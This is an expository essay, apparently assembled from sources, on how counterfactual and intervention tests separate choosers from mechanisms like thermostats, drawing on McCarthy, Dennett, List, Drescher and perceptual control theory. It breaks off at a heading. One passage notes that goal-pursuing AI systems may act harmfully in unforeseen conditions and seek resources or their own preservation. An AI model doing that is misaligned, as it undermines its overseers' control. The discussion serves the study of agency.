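# How counterfactual and intervention tests tell a chooser from a mechanism

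## What a chooser is, and why the thermostat is the test case

A chooser is a system that selects among options because of what each would lead to. A driver who takes the longer road home because the shorter one floods is a chooser. Few people would say the same of a smoke alarm, which sounds whenever smoke reaches its sensor. Philosophers, computer scientists and neuroscientists have proposed tests for telling choosers from mechanisms. Many of these tests use counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different, or interventions, in which an experimenter deliberately changes something and observes the result. The household thermostat is a recurring hard case in this literature because it does much of what choosers do.

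### How a simple thermostat works

A basic heating thermostat has a sensor, a set point (the temperature somebody has dialled in), a switch, and a wire to a heater. In older mechanical models, the sensor is a coil of two metals that shrink by different amounts as they cool, so the coil bends when the room gets colder. Once it has bent far enough, an electrical contact on its free end touches a fixed screw, current flows and the heater comes on. As the room warms, the coil bends back, the contact opens and the heater stops. Turning the dial rotates the coil, which changes the temperature at which the contact touches the screw.

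Engineers call this on-off control, and the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* describes it as the simplest form of control and the one in almost all domestic thermostats. Designers deliberately set the switch-on temperature a little below the switch-off temperature, because with a single threshold the heater would flicker on and off whenever the reading wobbled around it. The course notes *Relay Control* give the whole rule. Write T for the measured temperature, S for the set point and d for a small tolerance:

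- at or below S − d, the heater is on;
- at or above S + d, the heater is off;
- in between, the heater stays as it was.

The notes give a tolerance of 0.5 to 1 °F for home heating. With a set point of 68 °F and a tolerance of 1 °F, the heater starts at 67 and stops at 69. At 68 it may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last, so the device has one bit of memory. The rule uses nothing else, so it has no term for the heater's effect on the room.

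### Why the thermostat is awkward

If you open a window in January, the thermostat will run the heater until the room is back near 68 °F, or for as long as the window stays open. It senses, acts, corrects errors and reaches a target, which is more than a falling rock does. *The Road to Wanting*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, contrasts an ordinary rock rolling downhill with an imaginary object that keeps changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. Only the second behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom. On this account, the thermostat is among the simplest mechanisms that behave as if they wanted something.

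The language of choice also fits the device fairly easily. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) notes that one can describe a thermostat as "choosing" between heating and not heating, depending on whether it "believes" the room is colder than it "desires". He keeps the quotation marks because a mechanical description explains the device just as well.

Most people share this reluctance, as Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They explain it by saying that a thermostat merely reacts, without evaluating alternative possibilities. They sort systems into those that map input straight to output, those with internal states but fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own past activity, and they hold that only systems with changing rules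 could be agents. They list "on/off" thermostats in the first group and "Bang Bang" thermostats in the second, although both names refer to the same sort of controller. The inconsistency may arise because only a thermostat with a tolerance band has the one-bit memory. Neither group meets their condition for agency, but the example suggests that even a device whose complete rule fits in three lines is easy to misclassify.

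So the question is what a chooser has that this device lacks, and what experiment would reveal it.

### Mechanism, determinism and chance

People are mechanisms, just as thermostats are. List quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of a human being as an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless little robot. If people can still choose, then having circuits and springs does not by itself rule a machine out as a chooser, and the difference between choosers and thermostats has to be in the kind of mechanism.

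Determinism draws the line in the wrong place as well. A process is deterministic if its present state fixes what it does next, and John McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, showed how such a process can still weigh alternatives. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, split the process in two. One part works out the possible actions and the result of each; the other picks the action with the preferred result. For two actions a1 and a2 in a situation s, his rule comes to this:

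Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and otherwise a2.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers more wealth to less. One action would leave John with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so he takes the first. Anyone who knows the rule and the two sums can predict this, but the calculation still needs the result of the action John doesn't perform. The thermostat's rule has nothing that corresponds to Result. A chess program that looks ahead is as deterministic as a thermostat, but on McCarthy's account only the chess program chooses.

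Adding chance brings the thermostat no closer to choosing. If its maker fits a random-number generator that determines whether the heater runs between 67 and 69 °F, the device only becomes harder to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sets out a more careful version of this point, known as the problem of luck. Suppose someone decides to steal, and that up to the moment of decision there was a chance of deciding otherwise. Then two worlds with identical pasts could contain opposite decisions, and nothing about the person beforehand accounts for the difference. Defenders of indeterminist accounts of free will dispute that last step. They agree that indeterminism is at most one ingredient of free will, but disagree about the others.

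Philosophers still disagree about whether a deterministic system ever has more than one thing it *could* do. Almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a survey that List cites think free will is compatible with determinism. List holds that alternatives exist at the level at which we describe agents, even where the underlying physics allows only one path. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, replies with a probabilistic model in which, under List's own assumptions, deterministic physics rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents too.

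Experimenters don't need to wait for the outcome, provided they state which "could" they mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) takes a modest reading from planning programs. Such a program has to mark its basic actions as reachable before it can search through their consequences, and on this reading "could" is that mark. An *option* is then something the system could do in a situation, under a stated reading of "could". A thermostat has two options if "could" means that its switch has two positions, but none if "could" means that something inside the system marks both positions as available.

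### The vocabulary of the tests

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a small world that helps illustrate the remaining terms. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left does so with probability 0.30.

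The mouse's options are left and right. Its *policy* is the rule, written or implicit, that maps what it senses to what it does. Here, the policy is "go right". The thermostat's policy is the three-line rule above.

A *counterfactual* concerns a situation that did not occur. Kagan and colleagues give the example of a skilled poker player who loses through bad luck. The player would probably have won with other cards, and that matters when judging the player's skill, even though that hand was never played. Counterfactuals about a system's own decisions are trickier. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that an accurate description of a decision-maker shows a mass of transistors or neurons, with no obvious single place to substitute a different action. Experimenters mostly avoid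 this difficulty by changing something else (the input, the surroundings, or one internal part) and letting the system run.

Such a change is an *intervention*, which differs from an *observation*. Low air pressure produces both a low barometer reading and a storm, so a low reading is a good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand will not cause one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that a proper intervention must be "surgical", meaning that any effect comes only through the variable being changed. Handing out pills is a poor test of a drug if being treated is enough to make patients feel better. In a formal causal model, an intervention replaces the equation that normally determines a variable with a value set from outside. Holding a candle under a thermostat's sensor intervenes on the sensor's temperature. The heater goes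 off even in a freezing room, which shows that the switch depends on the room's temperature only through the sensor's.

The other terms come from machine learning. A *trained network* is a program made of many simple numerical units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called parameters, until the outputs score well. For example, a network that steers a simulated mouse might take a picture of the three squares and output "left" or "right". When training ends and the parameters stop changing, the network has a *frozen policy*. It still responds differently to different pictures, but the rule connecting pictures to moves no longer changes.

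While the network processes a picture, it computes intermediate numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from those numbers, such as which side the cheese is on. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use an *activation intervention*. They overwrite some activations in the middle of a run, say with those from a picture with the cheese on the left, and check whether the mouse now turns left.

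### Three things a test may look for

Tests with similar names often check for different things. Some check for *sensitivity to consequences*, which means that the system would come to act differently if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues compare a firm that sets a price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably change the price. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size. Similarly, if a thermostat's heater were replaced with a cooling unit, the thermostat would still switch the unit on in a cold room and leave it on as the room grew colder.

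A system can be sensitive to consequences without representing its alternatives. A learner that repeats recently rewarded actions will eventually change its behaviour when the rewards change, even if nothing in it ever represents what the other action would have brought. *Internal representation of several options* therefore requires something inside the system to represent the action it does not take as well as the one it does. McCarthy illustrates this with two programs for noughts and crosses. One examines the possible moves and their consequences, while the other looks up each position in a finished table. They make identical moves in every game, so no record of play could distinguish them. McCarthy concluded that whether a system chooses depends on its structure as well as its behaviour.

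Behaviour can still be some evidence against a lookup table when a system handles cases it has never met. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape pushes a lever left or right, and a prize then bounces off six baffles towards either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then handled the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would infer that it was following the bounces in its head. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because an ape that had found a short-cut rule covering all 64 would do equally well.

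The next question is *comparison of values*, or whether the system ranks its options and the ranking settles what it does. A program that lists every legal move and plays one at random represents options without comparing them. McCarthy doubted that frogs compare anything when they snap at flies, but he described evidence that would change his mind. Suppose part of a frog's brain responds to the taste of a fly in the mouth, and responds in the same way but weakly when the frog merely sees the fly, and that a frog facing two flies runs through both tastes in turn and then picks consistently by taste. The weak responses would represent the options, and the consistent picking would indicate that the frog compares them.

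A system can adapt without representing and comparing consequences, or do the reverse. If the rules of chess change, a chess program with fixed code will go on comparing moves by consequences that no longer hold. It has representation and comparison but fails to adapt. The trial-and-error learner adapts and may have neither. Two researchers who disagree about whether a system "really chooses" may be testing for different properties.

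### Why the answer matters

The distinction between a chooser and a mechanism matters in large part because it helps us predict behavior. Knowing only a system's rule lets us predict what it will do wherever the rule applies. If we know that the system selects actions for their results, we can also predict that it will try another action when its usual one stops working.

Responsibility is a further reason. List points out that judges distinguish a premeditated crime from harm caused by a sleepwalker. On his account, moral responsibility requires both free will, in the sense of choice and control, and a capacity for moral thought. Many animals may make choices without being to blame for anything.

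The distinction matters in practice for trained networks. Suppose the simulated mouse always found the cheese on the right during training. "Go to the cheese" and "go right" would then produce the same moves and the same score, so we couldn't tell from the training record which one the network had learned. If we then moved the cheese to the left, a network that had learned to go right would walk away from it, while one that pursued the cheese would turn towards it. A capable network that pursues the wrong outcome may be worse than one that simply walks the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues give this as a reason for wanting a formal test, since systems that pursue goals competently can behave harmfully in conditions their designers did not foresee, and may seek resources or their own preservation as a means to almost any goal.

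## What philosophers require of a choice

### Predicting a system from its goals

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made successful prediction the test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. He described three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The second, which is quicker, is to assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do. People can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, which Dennett called the *intentional stance*, is to treat it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, then what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly. If this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour across many cases, then on Dennett's account the system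 really has beliefs and desires, because having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

Dennett counted thermostats, clams and even lightning among the systems we can treat as having beliefs and goals, and doing so helps predict what each of them will do, at least a little. He wrote that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician told him that lightning looks for the best path to the ground and can be fooled into taking another. Dennett knew that some of these descriptions were little more than metaphors. He included them because he thought any attempt to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it handy to treat that way would either never end or end in an arbitrary ruling.

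The intentional stance doesn't work on everything, because it has to predict something that we couldn't have predicted as well without it. Dennett imagined someone claiming that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with those attitudes would stay put, and the lectern does. But everyone already knew it wouldn't move, and whoever invented its attitudes chose them to fit. Computer scientists have since built numerical scores of goal-directedness on similar comparisons between predictions made with and without the intentional stance.

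The thermostat is a doubtful case by that standard, because an engineer can predict it from its wiring. Dennett conceded that talk of its beliefs is mostly a crutch for people who aren't engineers. But he didn't want the verdict to depend on how clever the observer is, and he took up a challenge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick's challenge was whether people would have no beliefs if Martians understood human bodies as thoroughly as engineers understand thermostats, and could predict Wall Street particle by particle. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other movements of the fingers and vocal cords would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who saw only particles would not see what those movements have in common.

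Dennett argued that people differ from thermostats in how tightly they fit their surroundings. A thermostat's control mechanism can be disconnected from its sensor and boiler and used to regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. It works in each setting without internal changes, so nothing inside it is about heat in particular. Dennett then imagined adding parts: an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition makes the mechanism harder to put to another use, and more likely to detect a change of surroundings and adjust. Dennett named no point at which beliefs suddenly begin, and he credited even the simple thermostat with perhaps half a dozen, though about nothing very definite.

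The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who considered himself an ally of Dennett, wanted to stop explaining the simplest cases of behaviour by beliefs and wants. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposed that we may use such explanations only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have little in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and then brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical, the link between chemical and movement covers every case, and adding that the creature wants food explains nothing further. The want would explain something if the creature got food by many kinds of movement, after many kinds of sensory signal, and the occasions had only one thing in common, that it could do something to get food. We could then predict that it would go after the next meal without knowing which movements it would use.

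Bennett called this the *unity condition*. An experimenter can apply it by varying both the cues in a situation and the movements it requires. Because an animal may mistakenly snap at something that only resembles food, Bennett required only that the occasions be similar, given that animal's senses, to ones where food is available. The thermostat fails the condition because everything it does involves one kind of input (a cold sensor) and one kind of output (a closed switch).

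This seems the better verdict if the aim is to separate choosers from mechanisms. Dennett feared that any boundary would be arbitrary, but Bennett draws his where saying what a creature wants no longer unifies anything about its behavior. Still, a creature with fifty separate reflexes that all happen to bring it food might also satisfy Bennett's condition, without needing to compare one action with another.

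### Working out what would happen

Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, defined choice by that comparison. He distinguishes a *situation-action machine*, which follows rules of the form "in this situation, do that", from a *choice machine*, which works out what would follow from each of its possible actions and acts on the comparison. *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (Drescher, 2009) describes a virtual world whose program fixes everything that happens in it. An agent there can go one way to reach some fruit or the other way and fall off a cliff. It computes both outcomes, prefers the fruit and goes that way, much as McCarthy's greedy John does with his two sums of money. Drescher thought it made no more sense to deny that this agent chooses because the outcome was settled in advance than to deny that a computer adds up a list of numbers because the total was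 settled in advance.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) gives a worked example. Someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth 5 on a dry day and −5 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is 0.8, the expected value of walking is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. If the bus is worth 0, the commuter takes it, and should keep taking it until the chance of rain falls to one half, where the two options are equal.

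To identify a choice machine, an experimenter should change both the forecast and what the actions lead to. Changing the forecast alone isn't enough, because a commuter with the fixed rule "take the bus if rain is more likely than not" would switch at one half, just as a choice machine would. A good raincoat might reduce the penalty for getting wet from 10 to 2. Walking is then worth at least 3 in any weather, so a commuter who compares outcomes will walk even when rain is certain, while one who follows the fixed rule will still take the bus.

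The simple thermostat is a situation-action machine. Adlam and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a classification from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The thermostat belongs to the lowest grade, the "simple reflex agents" that apply fixed rules to whatever they currently sense, while a robot taxi that scores possible routes by time, cost and comfort belongs near the top.

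Anna Salamon, who has written on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave the steps plain names. A *could/would/should agent* has a list of actions a1, a2, …, an, which it labels as things it could do. It assigns each action a number U(ai), its estimate of the payoff it would get. It then takes the action with the highest number, which is the one it should take. Thermostats, rivers and evolution change the world without such a list.

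Salamon pointed out that this definition doesn't specify where the list and the payoffs come from, so one could build such an agent around any made-up set of alternatives. An observer could even describe a pebble as "considering" every possible motion and giving a payoff of zero to all but the one that physics dictates. The natural reply is that the list and the payoffs must be physically present in the system, not just in the observer's description, so that somebody could in principle find and alter them. An experimenter can then change one of the stored payoffs and check that the action changes only when the order of the payoffs does.

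It is less clear what "would" means in these accounts. A deterministic agent that is going to take a1 has to estimate what would happen if it took a2, which it won't. Drescher argued that the right estimate isn't always a matter of cause and effect. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which an extremely accurate predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Its contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than the opaque box contains. Drescher nevertheless recommends taking only the opaque box, arguing that if you did, the million would be there. Many people think the rational choice is to take both.

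An experimenter needn't settle the dispute but does have to allow for it. Suppose the predictor starts tossing a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box. Each action still causes what it caused before, but an agent that follows Drescher's reasoning should now switch from taking only the opaque box to taking both. An experimenter who looked only at the effects of the agent's actions would find no reason for the switch.

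### Alternatives at the level of agents

A choice machine needs alternatives in its calculations. Christian List thinks that a chooser must also really have them. He gives three conditions for free will:

- *intentional agency*: the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- *alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it;
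- *causal control*: those beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List starts from Dennett's method, deciding whether a system meets these requirements by looking for the best explanation of its behaviour. But he treats a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals as evidence that the system has them, while Dennett thinks that having beliefs and goals just means being well explained in those terms.

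The second condition seems to conflict with determinism, and List's answer depends on the level of description. Suppose a person's brain could be in either of two microscopic states, A and B, and a psychologist would describe her in both cases as thirsty, having read the menu, and undecided. Given the laws of physics, she will order tea if her brain is in state A and coffee if it is in state B. Anyone who knows that her brain is in state A can rule out coffee. But the psychological description fits both states, so relative to that description both orders are possible. List thinks this is the kind of possibility that matters when we ask what an agent can do.

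Taken alone, that argument would wrongly imply that a thermostat with a tolerance band has a choice. When the room is at the set point, the thermostat's heater may be on or off. Both states are possible if we describe the device only by its temperature and dial setting and leave out its one bit of memory. List can avoid this result because he counts only the alternatives that appear in the best explanation of the system, and the best explanation of a thermostat includes the memory. So the second condition depends heavily on whether we need to describe the system as an agent.

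In *Decision theory presupposes free will*, List (2024) argues that explaining people's choices requires assuming they could have chosen otherwise. His evidence comes from how economists explain behaviour. Offer someone an apple, a banana and a coconut, and she takes the apple. Offer only the banana and the coconut, and she takes the banana. Economists can explain both results with a single ranking by assuming that each time she took her favourite of the fruits she could have had. If she could never have taken the fruit she left, they have to say something much odder, such as that she wrongly believed she had options and the only real one happened to be her favourite. Her behaviour may still be entirely predictable. List doesn't drink alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order in a bar because they know his preferences.

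Our best explanations need alternatives, so List infers that the alternatives are real, just as physicists infer that gravity is real because they can't explain falling objects without it. The economist Itzhak Gilboa accepts the premise but not the conclusion. He thinks free will is an illusion, but one that is necessary for rational decision-making.

List illustrates causal control with a committee vote. His intention to vote "yes" counts as causing his arm to go up if he wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in similar circumstances. The exact firing pattern of his neurons is too specific to count as the cause, because with a slightly different pattern he might have had the same intention and raised his arm anyway. To test for this kind of control, an experimenter would intervene on the supposed mental state and observe whether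 the action changes.

The thermostat does well on that test. In a room at 65 °F, turning the dial from 68 down to 60 switches the heater off, and turning it back switches the heater on again. If the dial setting counts as a desire, that desire controls what the thermostat does. List still excludes the thermostat, because a mechanical description explains its behavior just as well.

List excludes a simple chess computer on the same grounds, and on this case he disagrees with McCarthy. We can describe the computer without mentioning choice, as a device that goes from each position to exactly one next position. But we usually specify the next position as the one that scores highest on the program's objective function, and List admits in a footnote that someone might take this as a sign that the description hasn't really eliminated the language of choice. The three-line rule for a thermostat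 contains no such function, so his case against the thermostat is stronger than his case against the chess computer.

List's standard also makes the answer depend partly on what people can explain. He says that if an AI system is so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals becomes practically infeasible, we could treat it as we treat people. Frank Martela goes further in a 2025 paper, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News, and concludes that agents combining a language model with memory and planning already have "functional free will". But someone might find a good mechanical explanation of such an agent next year, without the agent having changed. Experimenters would be safer treating the lack of a simpler explanation as provisional evidence of choice than as part of what choice is.

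### "Could have done otherwise"

An older proposal, which the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1912, avoids the question of levels. On this view, "she could have done otherwise" means that she *would* have done otherwise if she had wanted or chosen to. This can be true even if physics allows only one future, since it concerns what would have followed from a different want. It is also easy to test by changing the want, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the action changes.

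Two examples show what is wrong with saying that a person could have done something just when he would have done it if he had chosen or wanted to. Keith Lehrer imagined a man who won't take a red sweet because red sweets remind him of drops of blood. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, but his aversion makes him unable to choose it, so he could not have taken one. J. L. Austin described the reverse case, in which a golfer misses a short putt that he could have holed. He wanted to hole it and tried to, so it isn't true that he would have holed it if he had wanted to.

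Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, offers a more careful version. On his account, an agent can do something if some available *decision* would bring it about, and a decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. Whether a hiker goes left or right at a junction depends on her beliefs and desires, but no change in the beliefs or desires of somebody falling out of a helicopter will keep him in the air. Schwarz includes the decision because a simpler test, on which an agent can do whatever some variation in its state of mind would bring about, lets in too much. Some variation in your state of mind would have you believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and you can't believe that at will.

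Phobias are still a hard case. Schwarz leaves open whether wanting to touch a spider counts as a possible variation in the desires of someone who is terrified of them. An experimenter has to settle this question, because the answer determines which changes to make. The claim that a system would have acted differently if its goals had been different means little until someone specifies which goals it could have had.

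The simple thermostat again passes too easily. It would have left the heater off if the dial had been at 60, so if the dial setting is what the thermostat wants, it could have done otherwise. We have to assume that a system has wants before we can use the proposal to work out what it can do, so the proposal can't be used to test whether the system has any.

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the idea that responsibility depends on having alternatives. He imagined a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing. Black would rather not reveal this, so he waits. If Jones looks likely to decide against it, Black will step in and make sure that he does it anyway. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones couldn't have avoided doing it, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black hadn't been there.

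Critics ask how Black can tell in time what Jones will decide. If Jones's state beforehand guarantees his decision, the story assumes determinism, which is part of what the two sides dispute. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided the other way before Black could act. Philosophers have since devised cases meant to escape this dilemma, and they disagree about whether any succeeds.

The structure of the story matters to experimenters whichever side is right. A thermostat might have a backup circuit that turns on the heater if the thermostat fails to do so at 67 °F. An experimenter who jams the thermostat and sees the heater come on anyway might wrongly conclude that the thermostat has nothing to do with the heating, when on every ordinary day the thermostat is what turns on the heater. To get the right answer, the experimenter has to disable the backup or measure the thermostat's own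 signal as well as the heater.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use Frankfurt's example to develop an account of what responsibility requires. They hold fixed the kind of process that actually produced the action and ask what it would do if the reasons were different. Black never acted, so he isn't part of that process. If Jones's ordinary deliberation would have led him to decide otherwise when he learned, for example, that the act would injure a friend, then Jones was responding to reasons, even though Black would have stopped him from acting on that decision.

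Fischer and Ravizza require the process to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense and to act on at least some sufficient reason to do otherwise, though not on every one. Somebody who thinks $1,000 is too much for a concert ticket but sees nothing wrong with $2,000 doesn't show such a pattern. A person may show one if they always recognise when a price is too high, even if they sometimes pay it anyway.

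Martin Luther's refusal to recant shows how these views differ. Luther supposedly told his judges that he could do no other, and Dennett used the case to argue that a choice can be free without alternatives. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. On Fischer and Ravizza's approach, we needn't decide between Dennett and List. Luther had told the same assembly that he would recant if someone convinced him from scripture or by plain reason, and their test is whether his deliberation would have responded to such an argument.

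The simple thermostat fails this test. Even if there are good reasons to leave the heater off, such as an empty house, a tripled gas price, or a gas leak in the kitchen, a thermostat with the same coil and contact still turns it on at 67, because none of these reasons affects the coil. If we wired in a price signal or a gas detector, we would be testing a different process.

That last step is also the part of Fischer and Ravizza's account most open to attack. The account needs a way to determine when two episodes involve the same process, which is hard with people. For example, it is unclear whether a man who deliberates while furious uses the same process as when he is calm. This is easier with artificial systems, because an experimenter can run the same program twice with the same parameters, change only the reasons it receives, and check that nothing else has changed.

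### The lookup table

Varying the reasons may still not be enough, because a large enough lookup table could contain a suitable response to each one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used this possibility to argue that two systems could be alike in everything they do, and in everything they would do given other inputs, yet process information so differently that only one of them behaves intelligently.

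In his example, programmers have written and stored every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which the replies make sense. The number of such conversations is finite. A judge types a remark. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. The judge has an intelligent conversation for an hour, although the machine only matches strings.

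McCarthy's table for noughts and crosses works in much the same way. A similar table could be made for any chooser by listing every sequence of inputs it could receive over some period and what it would do after each. Because the table covers whole input histories, it can include a change of behaviour after signs that an action's consequences have changed. It would therefore do as well as the original chooser on a behavioural test of adaptation.

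One reply is that nobody could build such a system. Consider a small robot with 30 yes-or-no sensors. A table of responses to a single reading needs 2^30 entries, or about a billion, which is manageable. A table covering ten successive readings needs 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adlam and colleagues make a similar point about the walk to campus. A system could not store a separate entry for every combination of weather, buses, timing and goals, so one that does well across all of them must store something more general, such as the fact that rain makes walking worse.

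Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible, so its size doesn't refute him. Size does help an experimenter testing a real machine, as long as the task is big enough. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, and a lookup table for it fits easily on any computer, so playing it well is no evidence against a table. But if a system with limited memory handles millions of unfamiliar situations sensibly, that is quite good evidence that it isn't using one.

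Another reply is that someone or something had to work out which responses to put in the table. In Block's example the programmers did this, and he agreed that the intelligence on display was theirs. A table of good chess moves similarly contains the results of comparisons that a player or a program made earlier. We can say that the choosing took place when the table was made, not when it is used. Similarly, a thermostat's designer decided that a cold room calls for heat, and the device has carried out that decision ever since. To find where the choosing happens now, an experimenter can change the consequences of the responses and see what has to happen before the behaviour improves. If the responses stay bad until the programmers write new entries, the programmers are the ones adapting.

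The last reply is to test the system on situations the table doesn't cover. A one-hour conversation machine has no replies for the sixty-first minute, and a table compiled last year can't include this morning's news unless its makers happened to guess it. For any test fixed in advance, Block can imagine a table big enough to pass. But a real table was finished at a particular time. If the experimenter thinks up new situations after that, and keeps them unlike the old ones, each success makes it less likely that the system is using a table. These successes don't prove that the system compares options, since, like McCarthy's ape, it may have found a short-cut rule.

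Changing what a system has stored separates a chooser from a mechanism more sharply. Suppose that a robot decides each morning whether to walk or take the bus, and that an experimenter can alter what it has stored. If the robot compares outcomes, then reducing the one number that represents how bad getting wet is should change its decision on many rainy mornings and on no dry ones. If the robot looks up its decision in a table, there is no such number. Altering one entry changes what the robot does in one situation, so the experimenter would have to rewrite the entry for each rainy morning to get the same result.

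## The causal-model test: does the system adapt when its actions have different effects?

An experimenter who can't reach the numbers stored inside a system can still test it from outside. In the disturbance test, the experimenter pushes a variable off its usual value to see whether the system brings it back. In the changed-consequence test, the experimenter changes what the system's actions lead to, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether it starts to act differently. A household thermostat passes the first test but fails the second.

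### Opening a window

The disturbance test comes from the American control theorist William Powers. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argued that psychologists were wrong to treat behaviour as a set of responses to stimuli. On his view, which became known as perceptual control theory, organisms act to keep what they sense close to an inner standard, and they vary their movements to cancel outside influences.

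Powers saw the machine as a working model of the person rather than a loose analogy, because the engineers who built early automatic controllers first had to study what a person does when keeping a meter reading steady. The one difference he pointed out was that an organism sets its own standard, which he called its purpose, whereas somebody else turns a thermostat's dial.

Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, give the algebra of such a loop, and a simplified version for heating shows how it works. Let T be the temperature of the room, S the set point, and D the temperature the room would have with no heating. Suppose the heater adds G degrees for every degree by which the room falls short. Then

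T = G × (S − T) + D, which gives T = (G × S + D) / (1 + G).

With S at 68 °F and G at 19, a room that would be at 50 °F without the heater settles at 67.1 °F. If an open window lowers that unheated temperature, D, to 30 °F, the room settles at 66.1 °F, so the heater makes up 19 of the 20 lost degrees. An ordinary on-off thermostat compensates more crudely, by running the heater for longer.

An experimenter can find out what a system controls by disturbing one variable after another and looking for the one that hardly changes. Powers and colleagues describe a computer demonstration in which separate disturbances make a ball drift sideways, change shape and tilt. A participant picks the ball's position, shape or tilt and tries to hold it steady for a minute, using a single slider that affects all three equally. The program then identifies which one the participant picked, and it is almost never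 wrong.

The slider's position correlates best with the two things the participant is *not* controlling. The participant moves the slider to cancel the disturbance to the controlled one, which therefore stays nearly still even as the slider moves. Nothing cancels the slider's effect on the other two, so they move with it.

Onlookers often misidentify a person's goal. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, asked participants what a person was trying to do with a pair of rubber bands tied together. Most participants failed to see that the person was controlling the position of the knot.

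The disturbance test is therefore a good way to discover a goal that isn't obvious from watching a system. But passing it doesn't show that the system considers other ways of reaching that goal, since a thermostat passes with only a rule that connects cold to "on".

### Reversing the heater

The equations of Powers and colleagues distinguish two outside influences, the disturbance D and a constant Kf that converts the system's output into an effect on what it senses. Opening a window changes D. Replacing the heater with a cooling unit reverses the sign of Kf, so the thermostat's response to cold makes the room colder. The equations assume that the loop settles, but with the sign reversed it doesn't.

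The reversal matters because a control loop can absorb milder changes to Kf without changing its rule. If the heater loses half its power, G falls from 19 to 9.5, and the room settles at about 66.3 °F instead of 67.1 °F. An experimenter might see the heater running harder and conclude that the thermostat had adapted, when it was still following the same rule. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, found a similar contrast in chicks, which could reach a food cup that moved away half as far as they walked but usually failed when it moved away twice as far as they walked.

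People can adapt to stranger changes without noticing. In another demonstration by Powers and colleagues, participants trace a square on a screen while the program changes how their hand movements move the dot. Their hands move in a circle, but participants still feel that they are moving in a square, even after they learn the truth.

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Such a system is sensitive to the consequences of its actions, unlike a fixed rule. The definition depends on what a system would do under other conditions, whereas the competing compression-based definition from Orseau and colleagues scores only what the system actually does.

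### The mouse as a causal model

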